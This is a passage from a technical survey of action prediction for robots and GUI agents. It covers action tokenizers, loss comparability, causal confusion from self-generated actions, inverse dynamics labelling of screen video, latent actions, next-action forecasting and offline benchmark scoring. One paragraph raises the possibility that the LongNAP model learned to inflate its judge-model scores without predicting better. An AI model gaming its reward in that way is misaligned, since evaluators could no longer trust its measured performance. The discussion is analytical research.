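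Rounding also means that action tokens usually decode to slightly different actions, whereas text tokens decode to exactly the original text. *ActionCodec2* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encoded and decoded recorded demonstrations, then replayed them in LIBERO. The FAST tokenizer reproduced each action to within 1 mm, but the actions are small displacements, so their errors added up to about 40 mm over an episode. Only 90% of the replayed demonstrations still succeeded, although no model predictions were involved.

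In the paper's example, the available displacements are 10 mm apart and the arm should make three moves of 3.4 mm. Rounding each move separately gives 0, 0 and 0, so the arm never moves and ends up 10.2 mm behind. ActionCodec2 instead adds the leftover error to the next move before rounding, which gives 0, 10 and 0 and leaves the arm 0.2 mm from the target. In the replay test, this kept the drift below 5 mm, and 97% of demonstrations succeeded. The tokenizer uses about 9 tokens per second of movement, compared with 105 for bins, and the robot can execute each action as soon as its tokens arrive.

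### What a lower loss means

Language modellers have a widely used yardstick, perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log p(y_k \mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Even for text, perplexities aren't directly comparable between models that split the text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 16, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 32. Choosing among 16 equally likely options takes 4 bits and choosing among 32 takes 5, so the passage takes 1,000 bits under both models, and they predict it equally well.

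Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for differences between tokenizers. Both models also have to be tested on the same text, with the same preceding context, and neither should have seen the text in training. Under those conditions, perplexity can fairly compare very different language models, which is the best argument for using loss to evaluate policies too.

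The repair works because both tokenizers preserve the text exactly. Action tokenizers change the thing that the model has to predict. In *ActionCodec*, Dong and colleagues split the expected loss into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_\theta) + H(C \mid V, L)$$

The first term is the model's error. The second is the uncertainty in the tokens $C$ that would remain even for a perfect model, given the images $V$ and the instruction $L$. The loss can't fall below this second term, which depends partly on the tokenizer.

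Suppose that in some situation the demonstrators' joint positions are spread evenly over 1/32 of the range. With 256 bins, the positions occupy eight bins, and even a perfect model has a loss of ln 8, or 2.08. With 32 bins, they can all fall in one, and a perfect model's loss is zero. The 32-bin model has the lower loss but is less precise, because its bins are eight times as wide. For uniform bins, adding the logarithm of the bin width corrects for this. If the range runs from −1 to 1, both models then score −2.77. No such simple correction exists for FAST or a learned codebook, because their tokens don't stand for intervals of fixed width.

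Losses on real numbers depend on the units used. Liu and colleagues measure position errors in metres and errors in rotation and joint angle in radians. An error of 0.01 is then a centimetre for position and about half a degree for an angle, so an average over both has no clear physical meaning. Normalising removes the units but makes the result depend on the dataset. On a scale from −1 to 1, an error of one centimetre becomes 0.02 if positions in the training data span one metre, and 0.1 if they span 20 centimetres.

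Liu and colleagues noticed that part of their tokenizer's reconstruction loss came from motor and sensor noise, which makes no visible difference to the robot's movement. They therefore also measured the share of reconstructed actions that fell within a set tolerance of the original.

The main losses compare as follows.

| Loss | What it measures | What two models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Text cross-entropy | Probability of the actual next token | The text and context, plus the tokenizer or a per-character total |
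| GUI action string | The same, over reasoning and action together | The data, output format and token weights |
| Robot action tokens | Probability of the demonstrated token | The data and, except for uniform bins, the tokenizer |
| Absolute error | Distance from the demonstrated action | The data, type of action, normalisation and chunk length |
| Flow matching | Error in the velocity that removes noise | All of the above, plus how training samples the noise |

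The loss can still be useful for comparing two checkpoints of the same policy, or one design trained on increasing amounts of data, as in the scaling law that GEN-0's developers reported for their robot model. But researchers can't rank ACT against π0.5 by comparing their training losses, whereas they can rank two unrelated language models by how well they predict the same page of text.

### Observing an action and choosing one

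A language model generates text by adding its latest token to the context and predicting again, as if a person had written that token. This works well enough to produce pages of fluent text. Similarly, an agent's history contains the demonstrator's actions in training and the agent's own actions in use.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can go wrong even if the model predicts perfectly. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model learns from recordings of the choices and outcomes, which don't show where the prize is before the demonstrator opens a box.

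When predicting the demonstrator, the model correctly gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once it observes that the demonstrator has opened box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it picks box 1 at random, and the action enters its history. Since a prize followed the choice in every recording, the model again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a random choice carries no information about where the prize is.

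The demonstrator's action was evidence because the demonstrator's knowledge caused it. The model's action has no such cause. Ortega and colleagues express this with the "do" operator from the mathematics of causation, where $do(a)$ means that the agent sets the action itself. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $o$ the outcome, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

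$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ represents the evidence that the demonstrator's choice of action $a$ gives about the hidden fact $\theta$. It must be removed when the model itself chose the action.

The damage is greater when the agent has several attempts. In another of their examples there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model trained on such recordings tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability it should give to machine 3 being the best works out like this:

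| | Own action counted as evidence | Own action counted as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing machine 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After winning nothing | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, machine 3 looks better after the failure, when it should look worse. Counting the choice as evidence multiplies the odds in favour of the machine by six, and the failure divides them by only three, so each failed attempt doubles them.

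Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds with each method. When the model treated its own actions as evidence, it settled on the best machine in one run and mostly repeated a wrong one in the other two. In one of those two, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times. When the model treated its actions as choices, it tried more machines at first and moved towards the best one in all three runs.

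A GUI agent could get stuck in a similar way if it learned from recordings of office workers who knew which of five shared folders held a report. The workers would rarely open the wrong folder, and when a search found nothing, they might well try another keyword in the same folder. An agent that opened a folder at random could then keep searching there, because the open folder in the recordings was usually the right one.

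More recordings or a larger model don't help, because the model already predicts the demonstrators correctly. Ortega and colleagues instead let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says which action they would have taken. A fixed set of recordings can't replace this kind of training. If the model opens box 2 but the demonstrator opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens after opening box 2. Another recording can't fill the gap, because the prize may have been somewhere else.

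This makes no difference when the observation reveals the hidden fact, because conditioning on an action and choosing it then lead to the same prediction. In Cowling's task the green ball and the basket are normally in view, so the effect is probably small. It should be larger when the demonstrator relies on private knowledge, such as a user's preferences or where they put something yesterday.

A later thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), divides hidden factors into facts that the expert can see and disturbances that the expert can't see either. A policy can partly infer the facts from the history, but the disturbances only contaminate the demonstrations. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested imitation methods in simulated environments with such hidden factors. Every method that ignored the causal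 structure failed to learn useful behaviour, while their two methods sometimes did better than the expert.

### Language models have the same trouble

One argument for comparing action prediction with text prediction is that language models also have to continue from their own outputs. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used the term "exposure bias" for one form of this problem. During training, a language model predicts each word from correct preceding text. When it generates text, it predicts from its own earlier words, which may contain kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training, so errors can build up. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) shows that in the worst case the gap between a student model's text and its teacher's grows with the square of the text's length.

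Like recorded actions, recorded text doesn't show what to do in these situations. Ranzato and colleagues discuss an earlier method that mixes the model's own words into the training input but keeps the original sentence as the target. If the sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes a newer approach, on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own text and a teacher model supplies the targets.

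Exposure bias comes from imperfect predictions in unfamiliar situations, so a perfect predictor wouldn't have it. The model with the boxes has a different problem, because it predicts perfectly and still draws the wrong conclusion. Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then treats the name in its context as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continues on that basis.

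They also describe a related problem with asking a model for successful behaviour. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. If players choose at random, one in eight of them wins with three diamonds and one in four wins after starting with a heart. A model trained on these games and asked for a winning one therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This accurately predicts how winners started, but the model could have won every time by picking three diamonds. Most winners started with a heart only because random players rarely pick three diamonds in a row.

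Ai and colleagues make a request of this kind when they give π0.7 quality labels. But their data includes many competent demonstrations, so plans that need several good moves in a row are less risky for the policy than for the card player.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes removes the false evidence and leads, in the limit, to the best policy. They confirm the direction of the effect in simple games, and suggest it is one reason reinforcement learning makes language models more capable.

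### Which differences are of kind

Text has milder forms of both the imbalance between reasoning and action tokens and the redundancy of binned movements. FAST's last step is a technique that language modellers already used.

Predicting continuous movement differs in kind from predicting text. A predicted token either matches the next token in the text or doesn't, and the choice of tokenizer doesn't change the text. A movement has a size and a margin of acceptable error, and the encoding determines how much the loss reflects them. GUI agents fall in between because they output both words, such as "Terminate", and quantities written in digits, such as the position of a click.

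The difference between observing and choosing is also a difference in kind, but it separates two uses of a model, whether the model outputs text or actions. A language model that names the hero of a new story Maxwell can't be wrong, because its choice makes the name true. When the robot opens box 1, though, its choice doesn't put the prize there. A language model that answers questions about real papers or operates a phone can be wrong in the same way as the robot, and a good score at predicting what people wrote or did doesn't solve this problem.

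## Learning from recordings of people

Text comes with its own training targets because, as OpenAI points out, the "action labels" in language data are the next words. A video of someone editing a spreadsheet shows the cells changing but doesn't record which keys the person pressed. Recordings that include the actions are scarce. *CUA-Suite* (2026), the largest open collection of its kind, contains about 55 hours of expert desktop video with cursor traces. The web holds millions of hours of screen recordings, but developers who want to use them for behaviour cloning have to reconstruct the actions.

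### Working out what someone pressed

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the observations before and after it. If one screenshot shows a list of alarms and the next shows the clock face, the person probably clicked the plus button. Developers train the model on a small set of recordings with logged actions, run it on unlabelled video, and use the actions it infers as targets for behaviour cloning.

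It may seem odd to train a labeller on the logged recordings when they could train the policy directly. But labelling takes much less data, because the labeller has access to what happened next. Let $o$ be the screen before action $a$, and $o'$ the screen after it. Then

$$p(a \mid o, o') \propto \pi(a \mid o)\; p(o' \mid o, a)$$

The first factor is how often people take this action on this screen, and the second is how likely the action is to produce the next screen. Suppose people open the Clock app 5% of the time from a phone's home screen. If the next screenshot shows the Clock, the probability that they opened the app rises from 5% to nearly 100%, because hardly any other action leads there. A policy has to learn the first factor accurately, which means learning what people want. The second factor depends on the software and is often close to 0 or 1.

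The formula also shows where labels will be poor. When someone selects a sentence and presses Cmd+C, the screen usually doesn't change. The second factor is then the same for copying as for doing nothing, so the next screenshot can't help distinguish them. A screenshot from a minute later that shows the sentence pasted into another document is evidence that the person copied it. A good labeller therefore needs a long stretch of video rather than two neighbouring frames.

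Three kinds of model are easy to mix up here:

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Observations so far, sometimes an instruction | Next action |
| Inverse dynamics model | Observations before and after an action | The action |
| Forward dynamics model | An observation and an action | Next observation |

Work on GUI agents, such as *UI-Oceanus* (2026) and *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026), uses the last two terms in this way.

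OpenAI was the first to apply the method on a large scale, using the video game Minecraft. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play while software logged their keyboard and mouse input. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on held-out recordings. The team used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy on that video by behaviour cloning.

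Baker and colleagues also trained a policy directly on the contractors' recordings, and found that the inverse dynamics model was about 100 times more data-efficient than that policy. The model's labels didn't have to be perfect. In a smaller experiment, policies trained on its labels crafted more items as the model's training data grew to 100 hours, but gained little or nothing beyond that.

### FDM-1

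In February 2026 a small San Francisco company applied the same recipe to computer use in general. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the system, FDM-1, and its three stages of training:

1. Train an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled.
2. Use it to label a corpus of 11 million hours of screen recordings.
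3. Train FDM-1 on a portion of that corpus to predict the next action from the earlier frames and actions.

The labeller takes a stretch of video with a blank in place of every action. It estimates all the blanks, fills in those it is most confident about, and uses them to estimate the rest again, over 16 steps. It can therefore label an obvious paste first and then use it to find the copy. When the company used an ordinary cross-entropy loss for the labeller instead, typos were extremely common. A similar problem occurs when the parts of an action chunk are sampled independently, because each part is plausible but they don't fit together.

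FDM-1 outputs key presses, key releases, scrolls and mouse movements. It splits each mouse movement into a horizontal and a vertical part and puts each part into one of 49 bins. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, a horizontal movement can be anything from −1,920 to 1,920 pixels, so 49 equal bins would each cover about 78 pixels, too coarse for clicking many buttons. The company therefore made the bins exponentially wider for larger movements. With each movement, the model also predicts the position of the next click, which helps it move accurately.

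Unlike most GUI agents, FDM-1 doesn't start from a language model and doesn't write out any reasoning. Its input is video at 30 frames a second. A purpose-built encoder compresses about an hour and 40 minutes of video into a million tokens, so the history can include work from much earlier in a session.

To check the inferred labels, Standard Intelligence trained some policies on them and others on the contractor data, then compared the policies in closed-loop tests. The inferred labels gave better results on mouse tasks, such as hitting targets and manipulating interface elements. On typing and verbal tasks, policies trained on the inferred labels kept improving, but more slowly than those trained on contractor data. The company attributes this to noise in the inferred labels, which is plausible because some key presses leave no trace on screen, while a cursor is usually visible throughout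 its movement.

In the mouse result, a greater quantity or variety of video probably made up for the errors in the inferred labels. The two sets of recordings differ in size and content as well as in labelling, and the contractor runs ended early because they had begun to repeat their data, so the result doesn't show that inferred labels are more accurate than logged ones.

FDM-1's name is confusing because FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which usually means a model that predicts the next observation. FDM-1 predicts the next action, so in the table above it is a policy.

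### Tutorials with half the actions missing

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, did something similar for agents that work from screenshots. They collected about 10,000 hours of video, mostly tutorials, and kept the 7,377 hours in which a cursor was visible most of the time. Their inverse dynamics model has two stages. The first finds each action in the video and identifies its type, start and end. The second infers the details, such as where a click landed or what the person typed. They obtained 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

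They tested the first stage on 23 hours of recordings with logged actions. To test the second stage, annotators judged whether each of 500 labelled actions from online videos would plausibly have produced the change on the screen.

| Action | Share found | Details judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 80% | 74% |
| Click | 76% | 71% |
| Type text | 64% | 67% |
| Drag | 52% | 37% |
| Press a key | 8% | 36% |
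| All | 70% | 66% |

If these rates hold for the full set of videos, fewer than half of the original actions reached the training data with the right details. Shortcuts are almost entirely missing.

The data still helped. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on these steps and then on clean human demonstrations. The model reached 69.3% step accuracy on AgentNetBench, an offline benchmark, compared with 64.1% for the same model trained only on the clean demonstrations. On OSWorld-Verified, a closed-loop benchmark of desktop tasks, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, or to 13.3% with only half the video data.

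Other labellers have similar gaps. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, an open model, labels ten screenshots at a time. It gets the direction of mouse movements almost exactly right but is less accurate about the distance, and it can miss or invent actions that leave no visible evidence. *Watch and Learn* (2025) avoids paying contractors by having software browse the web and logging its actions exactly. The resulting labeller doesn't handle keyboard shortcuts such as Ctrl+C. The 2026 supplement to *Watch and Learn* argues that this matters little because most shortcuts have an equivalent menu item or button.

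A missing label changes what a recording appears to demonstrate. Suppose a presenter edits a document, presses Ctrl+S and closes the window. If the labeller misses the shortcut, the policy learns to close the window straight after editing, and it would have to skip saving to get a perfect score on these labels.

The labels also don't include the person's reasons for acting. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write a short rationale for each step, based on the action, the screens before and after it, and the presenter's narration from a minute before to a minute after. The rationale can therefore contain information that an agent wouldn't have at that step. For example, the narration used to explain a click might include the presenter saying "that didn't work" 20 seconds later.

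### Codes in place of actions

Video of people's hands poses a further problem, because even a perfect record of a hand's movement doesn't contain the commands a robot needs. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) addresses this by converting the video into one of a robot doing the task. An inverse dynamics model trained on remote-controlled robot demonstrations then labels the new video with robot actions. This model locates the wrist less accurately than a separate reconstruction of the person's hand does, so the method takes the wrist position from the reconstruction and the finger joints from the model.

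Latent-action methods do without action labels at first. In Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, the method is called LAPA and works like this:

1. An encoder receives two frames from a video, a short time apart, and compresses the change between them into a few symbols from a small codebook. A decoder has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier frame and this code. Because the code is so small, it should contain mainly what changed.
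2. The encoder labels all the video with codes, and a vision-language model learns to predict the code from the current frame and an instruction. This is behaviour cloning with codes in place of actions.
3. The developers replace the model's output layer and fine-tune it on a small set of demonstrations with real robot actions.

They compared LAPA with four alternatives on simulated block-pushing tasks. One of them, UniPi, generates a video of the task and uses an inverse dynamics model to work out the actions in it. These are the success rates, in per cent, on the kinds of objects included in training:

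| Pretraining | Same tasks, 1,000 labelled demonstrations | One task type, 7,000 labelled demonstrations | Real-world video, 1,000 simulated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Video generation (UniPi) | 22.0 | 20.8 | 13.6 |
| Labels from inverse dynamics | 44.0 | 72.0 | 18.0 |
| Latent actions | 62.0 | 73.2 | 33.6 |
| True action labels | 77.0 | 77.0 | 64.8 |

With 7,000 demonstrations to learn from, inverse dynamics labels did about as well as latent actions, but they barely helped when the video came from a different environment. Latent actions did better in that case, though still far worse than true labels. The standard errors for inverse dynamics labels and latent actions are 7 to 13 points, so the exact gaps between them are uncertain.

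One weakness of these codes is that they describe whatever changed in the video, whether or not the person or robot caused it. Suppose that between frames an arm shifts part of the picture by +1 or −1, and a passing car shifts another part by +3 or −3. If the code can represent only one of these movements, choosing the arm leaves a squared error of 9 from the car, while choosing the car leaves a squared error of only 1 from the arm. Training to reduce this error therefore produces a code for the car's movement.

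Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, proved a version of this for linear models and demonstrated a related failure in LAPA itself. They used two versions of the same robot recordings that differed only in the robot's appearance. The encoder received one frame from the first version and the next frame from the second. If the code had contained only the movement, the decoder would have shown the first robot in its new position. The decoder's output looked more like the second robot, so the code also contained part of the next frame's image.

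*Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions* (2026) reports that visual distractions ruined the codes, but that they recovered when the decoder had to reconstruct a version of the next frame without the distractions. Real video has no such version, so *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses an existing image-segmentation model to find the agent's pixels and counts errors only in those pixels. Its results matched those of a method that uses some true action labels.

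Bu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 41 design choices in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*, the largest comparison so far. On a real robot arm, pretraining on latent actions raised successes from 259 to 317 out of 400. They also checked whether developers could judge a set of codes without training a full policy, for example by measuring how well a small network recovers the true actions from the codes. Developers could use such scores to weed out poor designs, but not to reliably pick the best one.

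### Two tasks with one name

The methods described so far use recordings of people to build a model that acts. The same recordings can train a model to forecast what a particular person will do, and researchers call that next-action prediction too. A forecast is right if the person does what the model predicted, whereas a choice of action is right if it helps to reach a stated goal.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) studies how to forecast a person's next action. It uses frequent screenshots from the phones of 20 people over four weeks in 2021, totalling 1.9 million images and 1,837 hours of use. A vision-language model turned these into about 360,000 short descriptions, each covering about 15 seconds. Actions are recorded in phrases such as "Switched to W&B workspace, clicked 'Runs' icon" (W&B is a tool for tracking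 experiments), rather than as clicks at screen coordinates.

The LongNAP model receives the user's last 16 actions, but not their goal, and predicts the next eight. It first writes a line of reasoning and uses this to search its notes from earlier predictions about the same user. If the user has just received reviews of a research paper, the search might return notes about the user's habit of putting off writing and using Slack to divide up work. The model then reasons again with these notes and makes its prediction.

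Training uses reinforcement learning. A second language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares each prediction with what the user did and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Shaikh and colleagues count 0.5 or more as a match, which means roughly that the actions are the same but some details or the order may differ. In one example, the predicted and actual sequences both involve opening a dashboard of experiment results and inspecting the charts, but the user then switches to a terminal, so the prediction scores 0.6. Predicting music videos for a user who is debugging code scores 0.

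For the main test, they trained a separate model for each user on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The average similarity was 0.38, compared with 0.21 for ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model and 0.27 for the best prompted model, Gemini with examples from the user's past. A single prediction matched in 17.1% of cases, and in 25.9% of the tenth of cases where the model was most confident. At least one of 20 attempts matched in 36.3% of cases. A model trained on ten users and tested on five others beat the best alternative by only 13%.

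Gemini's scores were both the reward and the main measure, so LongNAP could have learned to raise its scores without predicting better. However, two of the researchers compared outputs by hand and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of its pairings with other methods. Some people were much easier to predict than others. One of the two highest scores, 0.46, was for a user who did little on their phone except fill in surveys.

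### The habitual wrong menu

Suppose a user often exports documents as PDFs. The command is in the File menu, but eight times out of ten this user opens Edit first, closes it and then opens File. Three systems could handle the first click as follows:

| System | Matches the user | Opens the right menu |
|---|---|---|
| Always opens Edit | 80% | Never |
| Picks Edit 80% of the time, File 20% | 68% | 20% |
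| Always opens File | 20% | Always |

If a user looking for a command in the File menu opens Edit 80% of the time, a perfect forecaster gives Edit a probability of 0.8. A developer who uses this forecaster as a policy, always taking its most probable action, gets a system that opens the wrong menu every time, more often than the user does. More recordings of this user wouldn't fix that, because the forecast is already correct. The best assistant would always open File, even though this would predict the user's actions poorly.

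The result reverses if the user makes the mistake only two times in ten. The most probable action is then File, and the forecaster does better than the person it learned from. Pooling many users has a similar effect. If one person tends to open Edit by mistake and another View, File is still the most probable action as long as most people open it. Taking the most probable action removes occasional mistakes and personal quirks but keeps any mistake that most demonstrators make in that situation.

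A model tailored to one person can learn that person's bad habits, which data from many people might dilute. Yet LongNAP predicted best when tailored to one person. Shaikh and colleagues have also built SleepWalk, a simple assistant in which a computer-use agent carries out the actions that LongNAP predicts. They recognise the problem, noting that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model's help with procrastinating.

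### When forecasting and choosing agree

One reply is that GUI agents and robots don't learn from people like this, because their demonstrators are usually competent and the instruction is part of the input. If everyone told to "export this as a PDF" opened the File menu, the best forecast and the best choice would be the same click. It doesn't matter much if experts take different routes, provided each one works and the policy sticks to one. This is a good argument for behaviour cloning on commissioned demonstrations, such as Li and colleagues' Android recordings, in which workers were given set tasks.

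Video from the web often doesn't show what the person was trying to do. Baker and colleagues trained a Minecraft model on such video, and they acknowledge that they can't ask it to do a specific task, because its only input is the game so far. In an hour of play, it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for human contractors. After fine-tuning on recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a house, it made 213 times as many tables as before. The new recordings may have taught it some skills, but much of the increase probably came from imitating people who all had a goal that required a crafting table. Fine-tuning on online videos of the early game, where players' aims vary more, multiplied the number by only 2.5.

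The model's ability to predict actions and its ability to play also diverged during the original training. After seven passes through the online videos, it began to get worse at predicting the contractors' actions, but the number of items it collected didn't fall. Baker and colleagues suggest that its predictions may have got worse because the contractors played differently from the people in the videos, or because the contractors' recordings looked different.

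Adding a goal to a recording afterwards helps only if the goal is the right one. A presenter might open the wrong menu on purpose, to show viewers what to avoid. If the whole clip is labelled "how to export a PDF", opening that menu is treated as a step in the export. An expert's action can also be wrong to copy if it depends on knowledge that the policy doesn't have, as with the demonstrator who knew which box held the prize.

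Even people who share the model's goal do not always show the best way to reach it. Baker and colleagues later trained their model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It then obtained an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of ten-minute games, compared with 57% for human players with the same objective, but made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5%, compared with their 12%. This training included a penalty for straying too far from the imitation-trained policy. Without the penalty, the model learned to chop wood and make basic items but got no further, probably because it lost skills learned from the videos before it had a chance to use them.

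## What a step-by-step score counts as correct

Offline evaluation treats the actions people took in a recording as correct, even if they took a poor route or opened the wrong menu out of habit. Evaluators must also decide how closely a prediction has to match the recorded action. A click might count as correct if it hits the same button or, under a different rule, if it lands near the recorded point. A predicted robot movement almost never matches the recorded one exactly, so its score measures the distance between the two. Papers often use different rules under the same metric name, which makes their scores hard to compare.

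### Five steps in a grocery app

These are the usual offline scores for GUI agents:

| Score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|
| Action-type accuracy, or type match | The predicted type, such as click or scroll, is the recorded one |
| Grounding accuracy | The predicted click is inside the target's box, or within a set distance of the recorded point |
| Text match | The typed text equals the recorded text, or overlaps with it enough |
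| Step accuracy, exact match or step success rate | The type and all the details are correct |
| Offline task success | Every step of the recording is correct |

The details must satisfy each benchmark's own rule, as *AnchorGUI* (2026) notes, and the rules can differ even within a paper. Yu and colleagues count a click as correct for grounding accuracy if it lands within 14% of the screen's width of the recorded point, but for step accuracy it must land inside the target's box. On a screen 1080 pixels wide, 14% is 151 pixels, so a click on a neighbouring button could count as correct for grounding accuracy.

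Some rules for text are looser than an exact match. In their training reward, Yang and colleagues accept text if its word-level F1 against the reference text is above 0.5. F1 is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both texts, so "don't cancel my order" matches "cancel my order" with an F1 of 0.86.

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if step $i$ of task $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. With $M$ tasks, $T_j$ steps in task $j$ and $N$ steps overall,

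$$\text{step accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{T_j}s_{ij}\qquad\quad \text{offline task success}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\prod_{i=1}^{T_j}s_{ij}$$

If the instruction is "add oat milk to my basket" and the grocery app is already open, strict scoring requires a click inside the box and identical text. Lenient scoring accepts a click within 151 pixels and a text F1 above 0.5.

| Recorded action | Predicted action | Strict | Lenient | Sensible? |
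|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the search bar | Click the search bar, 30 pixels away | Right | Right | Yes |
| Type "oat milk" | Type "oat milk carton" | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| Click the search icon | Click the microphone icon, 120 pixels away | Wrong | Right | No |
| Click "Add" beside a carton | Click the carton's picture, 400 pixels away, to open a page with its own "Add" button | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
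| Terminate | Terminate | Right | Right | Yes |

The same five predictions produce these scores:

| Score | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Action-type accuracy | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Grounding accuracy (clicks only) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Text match | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Step accuracy | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Offline task success | 0 | 0 |

Four of the five predictions are sensible. Lenient step accuracy is also four out of five, but it counts the mistaken click on the microphone as correct and the sensible detour through the product page as wrong. Marking the detour wrong is enough to reduce offline task success to zero.

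### What the recordings contain

Mind2Web, the main web dataset, stores the pages themselves, and a later multimodal version pairs them with screenshots. Its test sets measure how well a model copes with new tasks, new websites and new subject areas. For phones, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, compare the main datasets:

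| Dataset | Recorded tasks | Apps or websites | Average steps | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android in the Wild | 715,142 | Over 357 | 6.5 | High-level |
| AndroidControl | 15,283 | 833 | 5.5 | High- and low-level |
| GUI Odyssey | 8,334 | 212 | 15.3 | High- and low-level |

AndroidControl, which Li and colleagues collected, is the source of the alarm task. GUI Odyssey's tasks are longer because they span multiple apps. All three datasets contain screenshots and actions, but none marks the box around the element the person tapped, so evaluators who want to check clicks against a box have to get it from another source.

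AndroidControl helps with checking whether a click lands on the right element because it stores the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen and their bounding boxes. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026), which uses these boxes to test how well a model reads a screen, found that they often span a whole row. A click on the blank part of a row would then count as a hit.

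A high-level instruction gives the goal of the whole task, such as "buy a machine learning textbook on Amazon". A low-level instruction describes a single step, such as "click the confirm button". In AndroidControl's low-level test, the model receives the description that the worker typed before the action, so it doesn't have to work out what to do next. The description also usually rules out alternative actions that would otherwise be valid.

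ScreenSpot tests grounding alone, with no task to complete or next action to choose. The model receives a screenshot and a description of an element, and has to output a point inside that element's box. Yang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent scored 89.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, 85.2% on low-level AndroidControl steps and 59.3% on high-level ones. It could usually find what it was told to click, so most of its mismatches on high-level steps probably came from choosing a different action.

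### Why the published scores disagree

These are the best step accuracies, in per cent, that three groups reported in 2026. The "v2" datasets are corrected versions that Yang and colleagues made.

| Benchmark | Qu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, high-level | 79.4 | 61.1 | 64.3 (v2) |
| AndroidControl, low-level | 95.1 | – | 88.9 (v2) |
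| GUI Odyssey | 74.8 | 52.1 | – |
| Mind2Web, multimodal | – | – | 50.5 (v2) |

Differences between the models tested explain only part of the disagreement, because two of the papers report different scores for the same model, an open GUI agent called GUI-Owl-7B. On AndroidControl, it scored 72.0% in Qu and colleagues' tests and 40.4% in Yu and colleagues'. On GUI Odyssey, it scored 61.3% and 33.7%, respectively.

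Qu and colleagues gave each model the prompt format its developers recommend, left out steps in which the person opens an app, and skipped predictions of a type that the benchmark doesn't have. Yu and colleagues ran every model in one common framework and added the accessibility tree as an input. A model trained on one format may do much worse in another, which is probably the largest cause of the gap.

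For the same reason, these figures don't show that open models have overtaken commercial ones. Qu and colleagues report 79.4% for UI-TARS-72B, an open GUI agent, while GPT-5.6 scored 59.8% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 57.3% in Yu and colleagues' tests. A fair comparison would need to score all three models under the same rules.

A step-by-step score also depends on the mix of actions in the test. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) reports that clicks make up about 62% of the high-level AndroidControl test. Its 3-billion-parameter model matched 44.2% of the clicks, while the models it compared matched 68% to 81% of the scrolls. A scroll only has to go in the right direction to count as correct, so the same models would score higher on a benchmark with more scrolling.

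### Distances for robots and games

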